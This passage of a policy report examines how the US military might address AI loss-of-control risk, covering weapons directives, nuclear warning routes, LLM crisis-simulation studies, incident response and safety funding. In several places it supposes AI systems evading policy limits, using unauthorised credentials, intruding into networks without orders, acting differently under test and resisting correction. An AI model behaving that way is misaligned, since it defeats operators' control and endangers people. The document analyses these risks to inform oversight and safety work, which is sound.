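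*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points to a related gap. Some weapons are technically capable of full autonomy, but the Pentagon fields them as semi-autonomous because its policy keeps a person in charge of the decision to fire. Only that policy separates the two categories in such cases. This may be enough for a missile, but a system that plans might look for a way around the policy, so a cautious reviewer would classify such a system by what it is able to do.

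The directive's future is unclear. NSPM-11 gave the Secretary 90 days to update it and requires him to review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary about the danger of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) feared that weaker testing would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might deliberately trigger such an incident so that an ally would expel American forces from its bases. None of his six questions concerns a system that resists its operators, but the protections he wanted to keep, including the ability to terminate an attack, would also be useful against one.

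Congress may write some of this into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would require a means of intervention or termination, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also have the Pentagon's office of operational testing check that the systems work against adaptive enemies, though the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The House committee preferred to leave more to the Pentagon, and Congress had not enacted either committee's draft by early December.

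The Secretary can change the directive without waiting for Congress, most likely on a draft from the policy office.

### Nuclear command

A nuclear weapon must always work when the President orders its use, and it must never detonate by accident or without his authority. Specialists call this the always/never requirement. The two demands conflict because every lock that makes unauthorised use harder also adds a way for a legitimate order to fail. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, and some officers disliked them for this reason.

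AI software can help meet the "always" demand by finding a working radio link after an attack, but it endangers "never" if it reports an attack that is not happening.

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep people in charge of the final decision. The American nuclear review of 2022 pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use. The 2024 statement by Xi and Biden covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but gives neither country a way to check the other's compliance. The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 declares that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out such decisions, but sets no penalty. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft would go further and prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear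 weapon". The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier.

Most officers could easily support a ban on machines making launch decisions, since hardly anyone wants to delegate them. The information that reaches the President is a harder problem. He would have minutes to decide, and if AI systems had filtered the warning data, summarised the intelligence and ranked his options, he could still formally make the decision but have little basis for disagreeing with the machine. This is the passive loss of control that Kelly described. The word "informing" in the 2022 pledge covers the problem in principle, but a later administration can drop such a pledge without anyone's approval.

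A false alarm in 1979 suggests a practical safeguard, which is to check warnings against independent sources. That November, the computers at the North American air defence headquarters displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. The check worked because the sensors did not depend on the faulty display. If one family of AI models both processed the sensor data and wrote the summary, a single fault or deception could corrupt both.

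A commander who took this risk seriously would require at least one route from sensor to decision-maker that uses no general-purpose AI model, and have crews practise using it. US Strategic Command sets many of the requirements for nuclear command and control, so its commander could ask for such a route, and his initiatives group could draft the request. The President would have to approve any change to how he receives advice.

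### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play national leaders to study what advice AI might give in a crisis. In the best-known recent experiment, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model chose from a range of actions from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in to its opponent, however badly it was losing.

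Nuclear use was common in these games, occurring in 20 of 21, but the sample is too small to establish the exact rate. Even if the games were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. They were not fully independent, because they shared the same three models and a small set of scenarios.

The result agrees with earlier work. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five older models run eight imaginary nations over fourteen simulated days. All five showed some tendency to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than a hundred national security specialists in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the specialists agreed on many broad choices but differed significantly on particular actions. Comparing models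 with people matters because a high rate of escalation shows little about machines if people escalate as often in the same game.

In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter considers the warnings overblown. He objects that several of the experiments used unmodified commercial models, which no responsible military would do. He reports that in a counter-study, adding simple instructions such as "be cautious" or "consider de-escalation" significantly reduced escalation. He expects purpose-built systems with layers of safeguards to do much better still, and he fears that excessive scepticism would give less scrupulous competitors an advantage.

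Panter's finding weakens the claim that language models are warlike by nature. It is less reassuring about their use, because a model that becomes less aggressive when one phrase in its instructions changes might also become more aggressive when a hurried officer words a request differently. His expectation about purpose-built systems is plausible, but the counter-study did not test it.

None of these experiments can show what a model would do in a real crisis. The models had no staff to argue with them, and they may well have recognised that they were playing a game in which nuclear weapons were an option. The researchers also did not look for disobedience. A model that recommends a nuclear strike when its player has asked it to win is giving bad advice, which a commander can refuse. The results are therefore evidence about overreliance on machines, but they provide very little evidence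 about active loss of control.

Commanders could require testing on their own authority before a headquarters uses a model for planning. Staff could run the approved version through many crises with varied wording, have experienced officers play the same crises, and repeat the exercise whenever the supplier updates the model. Panter also wants the Pentagon to have its own technical staff to evaluate vendors' claims, so he and the people he criticises could agree on this point.

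### Planning for an emergency

The first signs of a loss-of-control emergency would probably look like ordinary security incidents. A company might notice that an AI agent had used a password nobody gave it. A cloud provider might find computing jobs that no customer admits to running, or the National Security Agency might see an intrusion into a foreign network that seems to come from an American laboratory. Investigators would sensibly look first for a more ordinary explanation, usually a criminal or a foreign spy.

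Current American definitions make the delay more likely. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" in terms of degraded performance and lost or leaked data, with malfunctions and enemy attacks as examples. A misaligned model that pursued the wrong goal extremely well would fit this definition badly. The memorandum's public orders never use the term, although a classified annex may. The simplest improvement would be to add a category for AI systems that act outside their authority or resist correction, whether or not their performance has suffered.

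Responsibility for the response is also divided. The company that runs the model can act first and fastest. The Federal Bureau of Investigation investigates crimes, and the Department of Homeland Security helps civilian networks recover. US Cyber Command defends the Pentagon's own networks and conducts operations abroad, but American law restricts what the armed forces may do at home, and a commercial data centre in Virginia is private property. On most civilian systems, the military would therefore assist at the request of others. Only the President could direct all these bodies together, and a plan that nobody had rehearsed would slow him down.

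The few published studies of such an emergency point to gaps in both the initial response and the last resorts. *Infinite Potential* (2025), from RAND, a research institute that works closely with the Pentagon, described an exercise in which players acted as senior American officials during a wave of destructive cyberattacks. They had trouble choosing a response until they had some idea whether a foreign state, a human group or an AI acting alone was behind the attacks. Threats and sanctions might work on a government, but an AI acting alone would have to be found and contained. Michael Vermeer, also at RAND, examined last resorts against an AI that had already spread around the world, including shutting down the internet and using nuclear explosions at high altitude to destroy electronics. He concluded that the available tools might not work and that some would themselves do terrible damage.

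These exercises and thought experiments depend on their designers' assumptions, and there is no real case to compare them with. Taken together, though, they support spending on preparation for the first hours of a response. A military could name the officer who receives a company's call and agree in advance which connections the officer may cut. It could also keep clean copies of important software offline. The Secretary could order all of this for military networks, but the President would have to order it for the whole government.

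Armed forces also need to be able to work without an AI system after switching it off. If a headquarters' staff can no longer plan an air campaign by hand, their commander will hesitate to shut down the model that does the planning. Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton proposed that the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills, and Liang reports that the Senate committee included this in its draft. The senators presumably had jammed networks and lazy habits in mind, but the same assessment would show whether a shutdown order was realistic.

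Responders would also need records of smaller failures. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that covers theft, tampering and incident reporting. The Senate committee would add a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate bill would also make the Pentagon tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests.

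Near misses are especially useful because a model that tries and fails to get around a restriction reveals something about its training without doing any damage. The military would see only a small share of these cases, since banks and software companies use the same models. A purchasing contract could require the supplier to tell the Pentagon, within a fixed number of hours, about serious misbehaviour by any closely related model anywhere. The under secretary for acquisition could add this requirement to new contracts without a new law.

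Some incidents would cross borders. If an American model broke into a Chinese military network without orders, Chinese officers would take it for an American attack. Both governments would want a way to tell the other quickly that nobody had ordered such an intrusion. The United States and the Soviet Union set up round-the-clock centres towards the end of the Cold War to exchange notices about missile launches and similar events. The American and Chinese defence ministries have a telephone link, but China suspended several military dialogues for more than a year after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan in August 2022.

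Such a channel would be technically easy to set up, but "our AI did it" would also be a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack, and a truthful admission would reveal a weakness that a rival could exploit. The two sides could reduce the first problem by agreeing beforehand what evidence would accompany a notice, such as the addresses the model was using and proof that it had been shut down. Commanders can propose and practise this arrangement, but only their political leaders can agree to it.

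### Would the military slow its own work?

The LessWrong author hoped that military leaders who understood the risk would choose their own AI research more carefully. Current programmes encourage the opposite. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"* describes a project called Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology companies compete to find and expand new ways of fighting with AI. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the 2027 budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for defences against drones.

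The Pentagon is also setting up a headquarters for this kind of war. On 30 September 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. His reason was that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers that normally belong to the armed services, such as those over equipment and training.

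*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the schedule Vincent obtained for setting up the command. The organisers were to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and send the President a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this type, but the memo says the Secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress passes no law. The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing or human control.

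The Pentagon made these plans without treating AI as an existential risk, so they cannot establish how it would act if it did. They do show how hard it would be for a newly persuaded official to slow things down. Contracts, careers and a four-star post now depend on fielding autonomous systems faster, and a worried adviser would be asking the people who hold them to accept delays because of something that has not happened.

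The history of nuclear weapons is a reasonable guide to how militaries would probably respond. The coded locks introduced in 1962 made American weapons harder to misuse, but the stockpile kept growing until 1967. Similarly, a military that accepted the danger of losing control of AI would probably keep its AI programmes and add tests and off switches to them. Some systems would be delayed and some would fail a review, but total spending might not fall.

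Delaying cheap drones would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence, although such drones can kill the wrong people. Training very capable general models has more bearing on loss of control, and private companies do most of it. The Pentagon influences this training as a customer and could influence it more by building models itself. NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop AI internally when commercial products are inadequate, and it calls for a plan for secure computing centres that could run next-generation systems. A Secretary persuaded of the risk could refuse to train frontier models in such centres until they had met a containment standard. That would restrain military capability work without slowing the drone programmes.

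The new command could even help with the more ordinary safeguards, by imposing one testing standard on the drone programmes now scattered across the armed services. That would depend largely on the commander, whom the President had yet to choose.

### How much would ordinary engineering do?

A sceptical officer could reply that good engineers already want nearly all of these changes. The Department of War says it established Directive 3000.09 to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, a purpose that does not depend on any theory of misalignment. Apollo itself notes that reliability and governability are long-standing Pentagon principles. JASON dismissed the existential fears and still urged more work on verification. If the changes are worth making anyway, advocates could leave out the argument about extinction and avoid the trouble it causes.

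The objection is mostly right about the changes themselves, and weaker when it comes to how far they would go.

| Change | Who could order it | Ordinary reason for it | What fear of losing control adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and control tests before purchase | The Secretary, using the Section 1533 team | An enemy may have tampered with the model | Normal training may have produced the fault |
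| Rules for AI agents that are not weapons | The Secretary, on a draft from the policy office | Agents can make costly mistakes | Limits depend on ability and access as well as on the job |
| A nuclear warning route free of general-purpose models | The President and Strategic Command | Software fails | One model could mislead people through several routes |
| Incident reports from suppliers | The under secretary for acquisition, or Congress | Engineers learn from failures | Reports cover related models that the Pentagon never bought |
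| A rehearsed emergency plan | The President | Foreign cyberattacks | The opponent may have no government to deter |
| Notices to rival militaries | The President, with the other government | Accidents can look like attacks | A government may have to admit that nobody is in control |

Reliability engineers usually attribute failures to chance or unfamiliar conditions, and they test a sample to estimate the rest. This method fails if the system can recognise the test and behave differently, and nothing in their usual approach would prompt them to look for that. But security specialists are used to opponents who hide. Apollo points out that a hostile insider or outsider could poison a model's training data to give it goals that commanders did not intend. An officer who has never worried about superintelligence could order deception tests for that reason alone, and they would look much the same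 as tests ordered by someone who has.

Fear of sabotage thus justifies many measures that reliability engineering does not, but it offers little support for those that require a large sacrifice or involve systems belonging to someone else. The threat of spies is a reason to guard a frontier model rather than to refuse to train one. An officer concerned with sabotage would also have little reason to fund a plan for dealing with an uncompromised commercial model in a civilian data centre.

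Belief in existential risk may also affect whether anyone does the work. The Pentagon endorsed Responsible AI for ordinary engineering reasons, then left most of the central posts for it empty. Officials who thought human survival was at stake might have filled them, though wanting reliable software was already reason enough to do so.

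## What could defence money and staff add to safety research?

In 2026, adding the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's entire budget to AI safety research would not double the amount private donors expect to give. The first argument in the LessWrong question, that the military could multiply the field's resources tenfold overnight, was plausible a few years ago, when donors spent far less.

### Ten times what?

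The author's figure of $3 billion a year for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency looks too high. The agency reported gross costs of $1.94 billion for fiscal year 2025, about 4 per cent less than the year before. For 2026, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows $582 million for the agency's research. The Department of War's *Exhibit O-1* (2026), which covers running costs, adds $753 million for the agency itself and $283 million for Cooperative Threat Reduction, its programme of help to other countries. That makes about $1.62 billion, excluding equipment purchases, and the request for 2027 is almost the same. The author may also have counted the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence programme, which has a separate account but has its early research managed by the agency. Adding that programme's $1.12 billion for research and development brings the total to $2.7 billion.

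DARPA is larger, with $4.79 billion in 2026 and a request for $5.04 billion in 2027.

Nobody publishes an official figure for worldwide spending on AI safety. The best recent count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists the main grantmakers. Its entries add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants puts its commitments at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026.

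These totals are rough. Manifund counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and $250 million of the 2026 figure is Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which has not published a list of its AI grants. Manifund also leaves out spending by governments and by AI companies on their own safety teams, so the true total is probably higher.

Multiplying spending by ten means adding nine times the present amount, and the table compares that increase with the two agencies' 2026 budgets. The 2024 row counts only Coefficient Giving's commitments, so it understates world spending that year.

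| Starting point | Safety spending | Share of the threat agency's budget needed to double it | Extra cost of multiplying it by ten | Share of the threat agency's budget | Share of DARPA's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | 10% | $1.5 billion | 93% | 32% |
| 2025 | $566 million | 35% | $5.1 billion | 315% | 106% |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | 114% | $16.7 billion | 1,030% | 348% |

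A tenfold increase in safety research funding from its 2024 level would have taken about half of the $3 billion budget the author assumed. That would have been an extraordinary decision, but a possible one. Donors have since provided much of that increase.

The Pentagon as a whole could still afford the tenfold increase. The $16.7 billion is about 8 per cent of its $210 billion budget for research, development and testing in 2026. The Pentagon has no single budget line for AI, but the largest related request is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose funding would rise from $226 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion in 2027. Less than a third of that would pay for the increase. However, nearly all of the group's request is "mandatory" money, which Congress would have to approve outside the annual defence spending bill. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists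 $102.5 billion of such money for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The Army's three research lines with AI in their names, worth $68 million in 2026, get nothing in the 2027 request, although the work may continue under other headings.

"Overnight" is the weakest part of the claim. American officials cannot legally spend more than Congress has appropriated, or spend money before Congress appropriates it, and the Pentagon needs the agreement of congressional committees to move large sums between programmes. It also starts preparing each budget more than a year before the money arrives. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's budget line for basic research, where a study of misalignment would fit most easily, is $15.5 million. A convinced chief scientist could probably find a few million dollars quickly.

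### What is in short supply?

Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for the same organisation, makes the point in its title. Recruiters naturally stress the need for recruits. But Coefficient Giving also wants other donors to join it, and saying that money is not the main constraint could discourage them, so the claim is fairly credible.

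The small number of people in the field also limits what extra money could add. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety that year and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. If the technical workforce kept doubling every three years, it would take about ten years to grow tenfold. Grants, by contrast, more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. Some of the extra money can go on computing and better salaries, but a sudden defence budget on top would mostly bid for the same people.

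Private funding may also keep growing. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation as the likely main channels for donations from a wave of new fortunes. But that growth could stop, because the field depends on a few donors whose wealth is tied to technology companies. A defence programme would be a useful second source of money if the AI boom ended, which is a better argument for it than how much it would multiply current funding.

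Pentagon laboratories and contractors employ many engineers who already know how to test dangerous systems, and some could retrain for AI safety research. Hiring established AI researchers would be harder because the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. Manifund lists engineering jobs paying $250,000 to $350,000 at a ten-person organisation that administers grants, and frontier AI companies pay far more.

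Security clearances further limit who can do the work. They normally go only to American citizens, and a top-secret investigation often takes more than six months. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States were born elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. An unclassified programme run through universities avoids most of this problem, but its researchers would not have the access to secrets that would set defence research apart.

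Federal hiring rules have exceptions that could let a well-known safety researcher run a government programme without spending a career in government. DARPA can appoint scientists outside the usual civil service procedures, and its programme managers typically stay for three to five years. Federal agencies can also borrow professors from universities. Wernher von Braun is a less encouraging example because the Army acquired a whole working team, which is harder to arrange than one appointment. It brought him from Germany with more than a hundred of his colleagues, under a secret programme that got round normal immigration rules, and he worked for the Army for about fifteen years before moving to NASA.

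Computing power is scarce inside government too. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, say the defence community has little ability to use the most powerful models for much of its important work. They mainly blame a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement. The Pentagon's supercomputer modernisation programme has $237 million in 2026 and a request for $215 million in 2027. Its machines already have other users, so a safety programme would need new machines or a share of the secure computing centres that the President's June memorandum calls for.

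The military's best contribution may be access to models. Researchers outside the AI companies can usually send questions to a frontier model but cannot examine the numbers inside it or see how it developed during training. Much of the work on detecting hidden goals needs both. The Pentagon is a large customer and could make such access a condition of some contracts, then let researchers with security clearances study the model on secure computers. It could also test models against realistic copies of military networks and use classified knowledge of weapons to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Charities cannot buy any of this, and it costs much less than $16.7 billion a year.

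### What DARPA has produced

DARPA has funded work on trustworthy AI for about a decade, and its record is respectable. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid eleven teams to build systems that could explain their decisions. The programme's managers later reported that users preferred systems with explanations. But the explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need help, and the effort of reading them sometimes made performance worse. This finding is useful because it suggests that explanations alone may not keep a commander in control.

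Assured Autonomy, another programme from those years, developed mathematical checks and live monitors for machines that contain neural networks. One team added a monitor to an aircraft that steered itself along a runway by camera. The monitor could slow or stop the aircraft when the network's output looked unreliable. A third programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, studied attacks such as printed patterns that make a vision system misidentify an object. Its researchers released free testing software, and DARPA passed the results to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024.

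These programmes produced tools that other people could use, so defence research on AI reliability can be useful. But DARPA studied how a human enemy could deceive a machine. Its researchers did not look for machines that deceive their own operators, and their systems were too limited for the question to arise.

AI Forge comes closer to research on misalignment. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a joint effort with the National Science Foundation and the government's centre for AI standards. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* adds a fourth subject, assurance, and lists questions for researchers. These include how people can "maintain effective authority over agents" as missions change and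 AI becomes more capable, and whether they can detect an emerging failure early enough to act. A researcher worried about misalignment could work on either question as written.

DARPA (2026) says AI Forge will complement commercial work by focusing on fundamental research for national security, and hopes frontier companies will then invest in the same directions. This is a sensible use of a small budget. DARPA also intends the research to help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. As with Responsible AI, the programme's success could therefore mean more AI in use as well as safer AI.

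AI Forge has been slow to start. An undated count in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's online forum, shows 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. Abstracts for a second round of one-year awards, worth about $1.5 million each, were due on 6 November 2026, about fifteen months after the Action Plan. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's entire basic research budget would pay for ten awards of that size. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted on LessWrong, limits each university to one response, approved by its vice-president for research or someone of similar rank. By contrast, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. If advanced AI is only a few years away, fifteen months is a large part of the time available, although a quick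 grant may be a bad one.

DARPA's two-week alignment trials suggest that it can also work quickly on a small scale.

### The cost of useless research

Managers of the large, useless programme that the LessWrong author feared would want results to show their superiors, and the easiest results to show are things they can count, such as papers, workshops and people trained. The sample accomplishments in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's annual report illustrate this. They include training 32 Moldovan border police and 20 members of a Moroccan forensic institute, and disposing of a million pounds of a chemical used to make missile fuel. The chemical is gone, but the training is valuable only if someone later uses it to stop a smuggler. An alignment programme would have plenty of results like the training and few like the chemical, because there is no agreed way to measure how much safer a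 piece of research has made the world.

Private funders have administrative troubles too. Manifund quotes the head of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the older AI safety funders, as saying that its 2026 process created "confusion and uncertainty" and that some recommended applications never went forward. But a donor can change a bad process the following year, whereas a government programme is harder to change once it has contractors and supports jobs in the districts of members of Congress.

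The author replied that the military's attention and authority would help even if its research were worthless. This holds only if the poor research doesn't draw resources away from good research. If money were scarce and researchers plentiful, a wasted defence budget would cost taxpayers money without harming the field. But there are only about 600 technical safety researchers in the world, so a programme that hired 100 of them to write compliance reports would take a sixth of the field away from better work.

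Poor research can also give people false reassurance. Suppose a Pentagon laboratory develops a weak test for deception and a frontier model passes it. The company will advertise the result, and officials without technical training will have little reason to doubt it. The authority the author hoped for would then make the wrong conclusion more credible. The reply is strongest for a modest programme that draws on engineers from outside the field and publishes its methods so that critics can find the faults.

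### Nunn–Lugar

The best precedent for spending defence money to reduce an existential danger is the programme now called Cooperative Threat Reduction. In late 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing and had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons. A few specialists, including the physicist Ashton Carter, persuaded Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that the United States should help pay to secure and dismantle them. President George H. W. Bush's administration had shown little enthusiasm, but the Senate agreed by 86 votes to 8, and Congress allowed the Pentagon to use up to $400 million of its existing funds. Carter later oversaw the programme from the Pentagon's policy office.

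This is close to what the LessWrong author had in mind, because a few people argued a case on its merits and the money followed within weeks. But the people whose support decided the outcome were senators with votes, and the weapons they worried about already existed.

By 2013 American money had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles and 33 missile submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their soil. Arms control treaties required some of these cuts anyway, so the programme was not responsible for all of them. The Pentagon also wasted about $100 million on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel before learning that Russia had already used the fuel to launch satellites. The programme survived this embarrassment because its other results were easy to verify, since an inspector could see,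 for example, that workers had cut up a submarine.

The programme also worked because the weapons' owners wanted the help. Russia had weapons it could not afford to guard. By 2012 it was richer and less friendly, and declined to renew the agreement, which expired the following year. The programme continues elsewhere on a smaller scale, and the Pentagon wants to cut its budget from $283 million to $221 million in 2027.

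AI resembles this case mainly in the need to guard something dangerous that already exists. A few companies hold the most capable models, and the Pentagon could pay for better protection against theft or for equipment to verify an agreement. Dismantling has no good equivalent, because anyone with access to a model can copy it, so destroying one copy does little to show that the model is gone. The owners are also rich companies that want to keep their products. Nunn–Lugar required little new science because engineers already knew how to take a missile apart, whereas nobody yet knows how to make sure that a superintelligence is safe.

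### Biodefence after 2001

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress responded with the kind of funding increase that the LessWrong author wanted for AI. Biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health, the main civilian funder of medical research, grew thirtyfold in two years, from about $50 million in 2001 to roughly $1.5 billion in 2003. This shows that a government can expand a small research field very quickly when it is frightened enough.

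Biodefence money paid for vaccines, treatments and better laboratories, some of which helped against natural diseases such as Ebola. It also drew scientists to the subjects it funded. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that grants for work on a few likely bioweapons had risen fifteenfold since the late 1990s, while grants for other disease-causing bacteria had fallen by about a quarter. Some of the growth in biodefence research therefore came from moving people who were already doing useful work, and a crash programme in AI safety might have the same effect.

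More dangerously, the expansion increased the number of places that held pathogens, because scientists usually need samples of a pathogen to develop a defence against it. The Government Accountability Office found that the number of high-containment laboratories registered to handle the most dangerous agents had risen from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. No single agency was responsible for deciding how many the country needed or for assessing their combined risk. In 2015 the Pentagon admitted that an Army site in Utah had for years been sending live anthrax, which its staff believed they had killed, to a total of nearly 200 laboratories.

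In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, had sent the anthrax letters. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not conclusive. If the FBI was right, more people were given access to pathogens in response to an attack by someone who already had access.

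Nunn–Lugar reduced the amount of dangerous material in the world, while biodefence put it in more people's hands. AI safety research could do either, depending on the work. Studying the inner workings of an existing model adds little danger. But some researchers deliberately train deceptive models to check whether their tests can detect the deception, and others build agents that can attack networks so they can learn what a rogue system could do. This work is fairly safe with small, weak models, but the danger grows with the model's ability, and a leaked model can spread further than a stolen vial of a pathogen.

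A defence laboratory would be drawn to the riskier kind of work. Generous and colleagues warn that a powerful rogue AI could be a new kind of enemy and might be impossible to deter, yet the first need they list is a large effort to explore how AI could create threats to security. They argue that nobody can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover, so the United States has to try it. Biodefence planners reasoned similarly about pathogens. The argument has some force, because a country cannot prepare for a weapon it has never imagined, but the researchers would be making the dangerous discoveries themselves.

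Officials could reduce this danger by putting most of a new safety budget into interpretability and control, and by keeping a register of every project that creates a dangerous capability. One office would need the power to refuse new ones. American biodefence had no office with that power while its laboratories multiplied.

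## Would military backing make the risk more credible?

The LessWrong author valued the military's reputation more than its money, because it could lend legitimacy to existing proposals to slow AI down. Americans trust their armed forces, although less than they once did, and trust differs widely between the parties. But most Americans already worry about AI, and the history of climate change suggests that people can accept a military warning without supporting any policy to address the danger.

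### Who trusts the armed forces?

Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,001 American adults, found that 61 per cent had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military. Only small business ranked higher, at 67 per cent, and Congress was at 9 per cent. Confidence in the military was 82 per cent in 2009 and 72 per cent in 2020. In the 2026 survey, it was 45 per cent among adults under 35 and 72 per cent among those aged 55 and over.

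The parties differ even more than the generations do. The table shows the share of each group with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in four institutions.

| Institution | All adults | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The military | 61% | 88% | 61% | 42% |
| Higher education | 38% | 23% | 39% | 50% |
| Large technology companies | 20% | 29% | 19% | 13% |
| The presidency | 27% | 74% | 20% | 4% |

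Republicans trust the military almost four times as much as they trust universities, so a general who warned about advanced AI could reach many people who would ignore a professor. A general would have no such advantage among Democrats. If each party made up about a third of the sample, each party's figure could be off by about seven percentage points, so the difference between 42 and 50 per cent may mean little.

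Some of the party gap may depend on who is President. Gallup found in 2025 that Democrats' average confidence in nine major institutions had fallen below 30 per cent, while Republicans' average was lowest under President Biden.

Democrats might find retired officers more credible than the Pentagon. Maese reports in *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* that 70 per cent of Democrats and 91 per cent of Republicans would trust a person with military experience to perform well in office. Those figures include people who answered "a fair amount", so the threshold for trust was lower than in the question about the military as an institution.

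Abroad, median confidence in the military is 72 per cent, higher than in courts, banks, elections or national governments, according to Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026). Respondents were rating their own armed forces, so a French general would probably persuade the French public better than an American general would.

### What people already think about AI

In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and a tenth said they were more excited than concerned. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll two years earlier, 61 per cent of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters rated society-wide risks from AI as more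 likely and more serious than AI experts did.

The public therefore needs less persuading than the LessWrong argument assumes. It probably lacks urgency, since few people vote on the issue. A military campaign might add some, but it could also turn a worry that both parties share into a partisan one. If the Pentagon became the best-known source of warnings about loss of control, Republicans might worry more, while Democrats might suspect the warnings were a pretext for military spending.

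*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries that compared support for different kinds of AI regulation. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Their preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace. A defence ministry can offer government authority but is unlikely to produce international rules.

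A larger survey suggests that fear of AI may not lead people towards restraint. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. It covered six military uses of AI, which varied in whether they involved killing and how much people controlled them. Fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country. Belief that AI is beneficial best predicted support across all six uses, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy.

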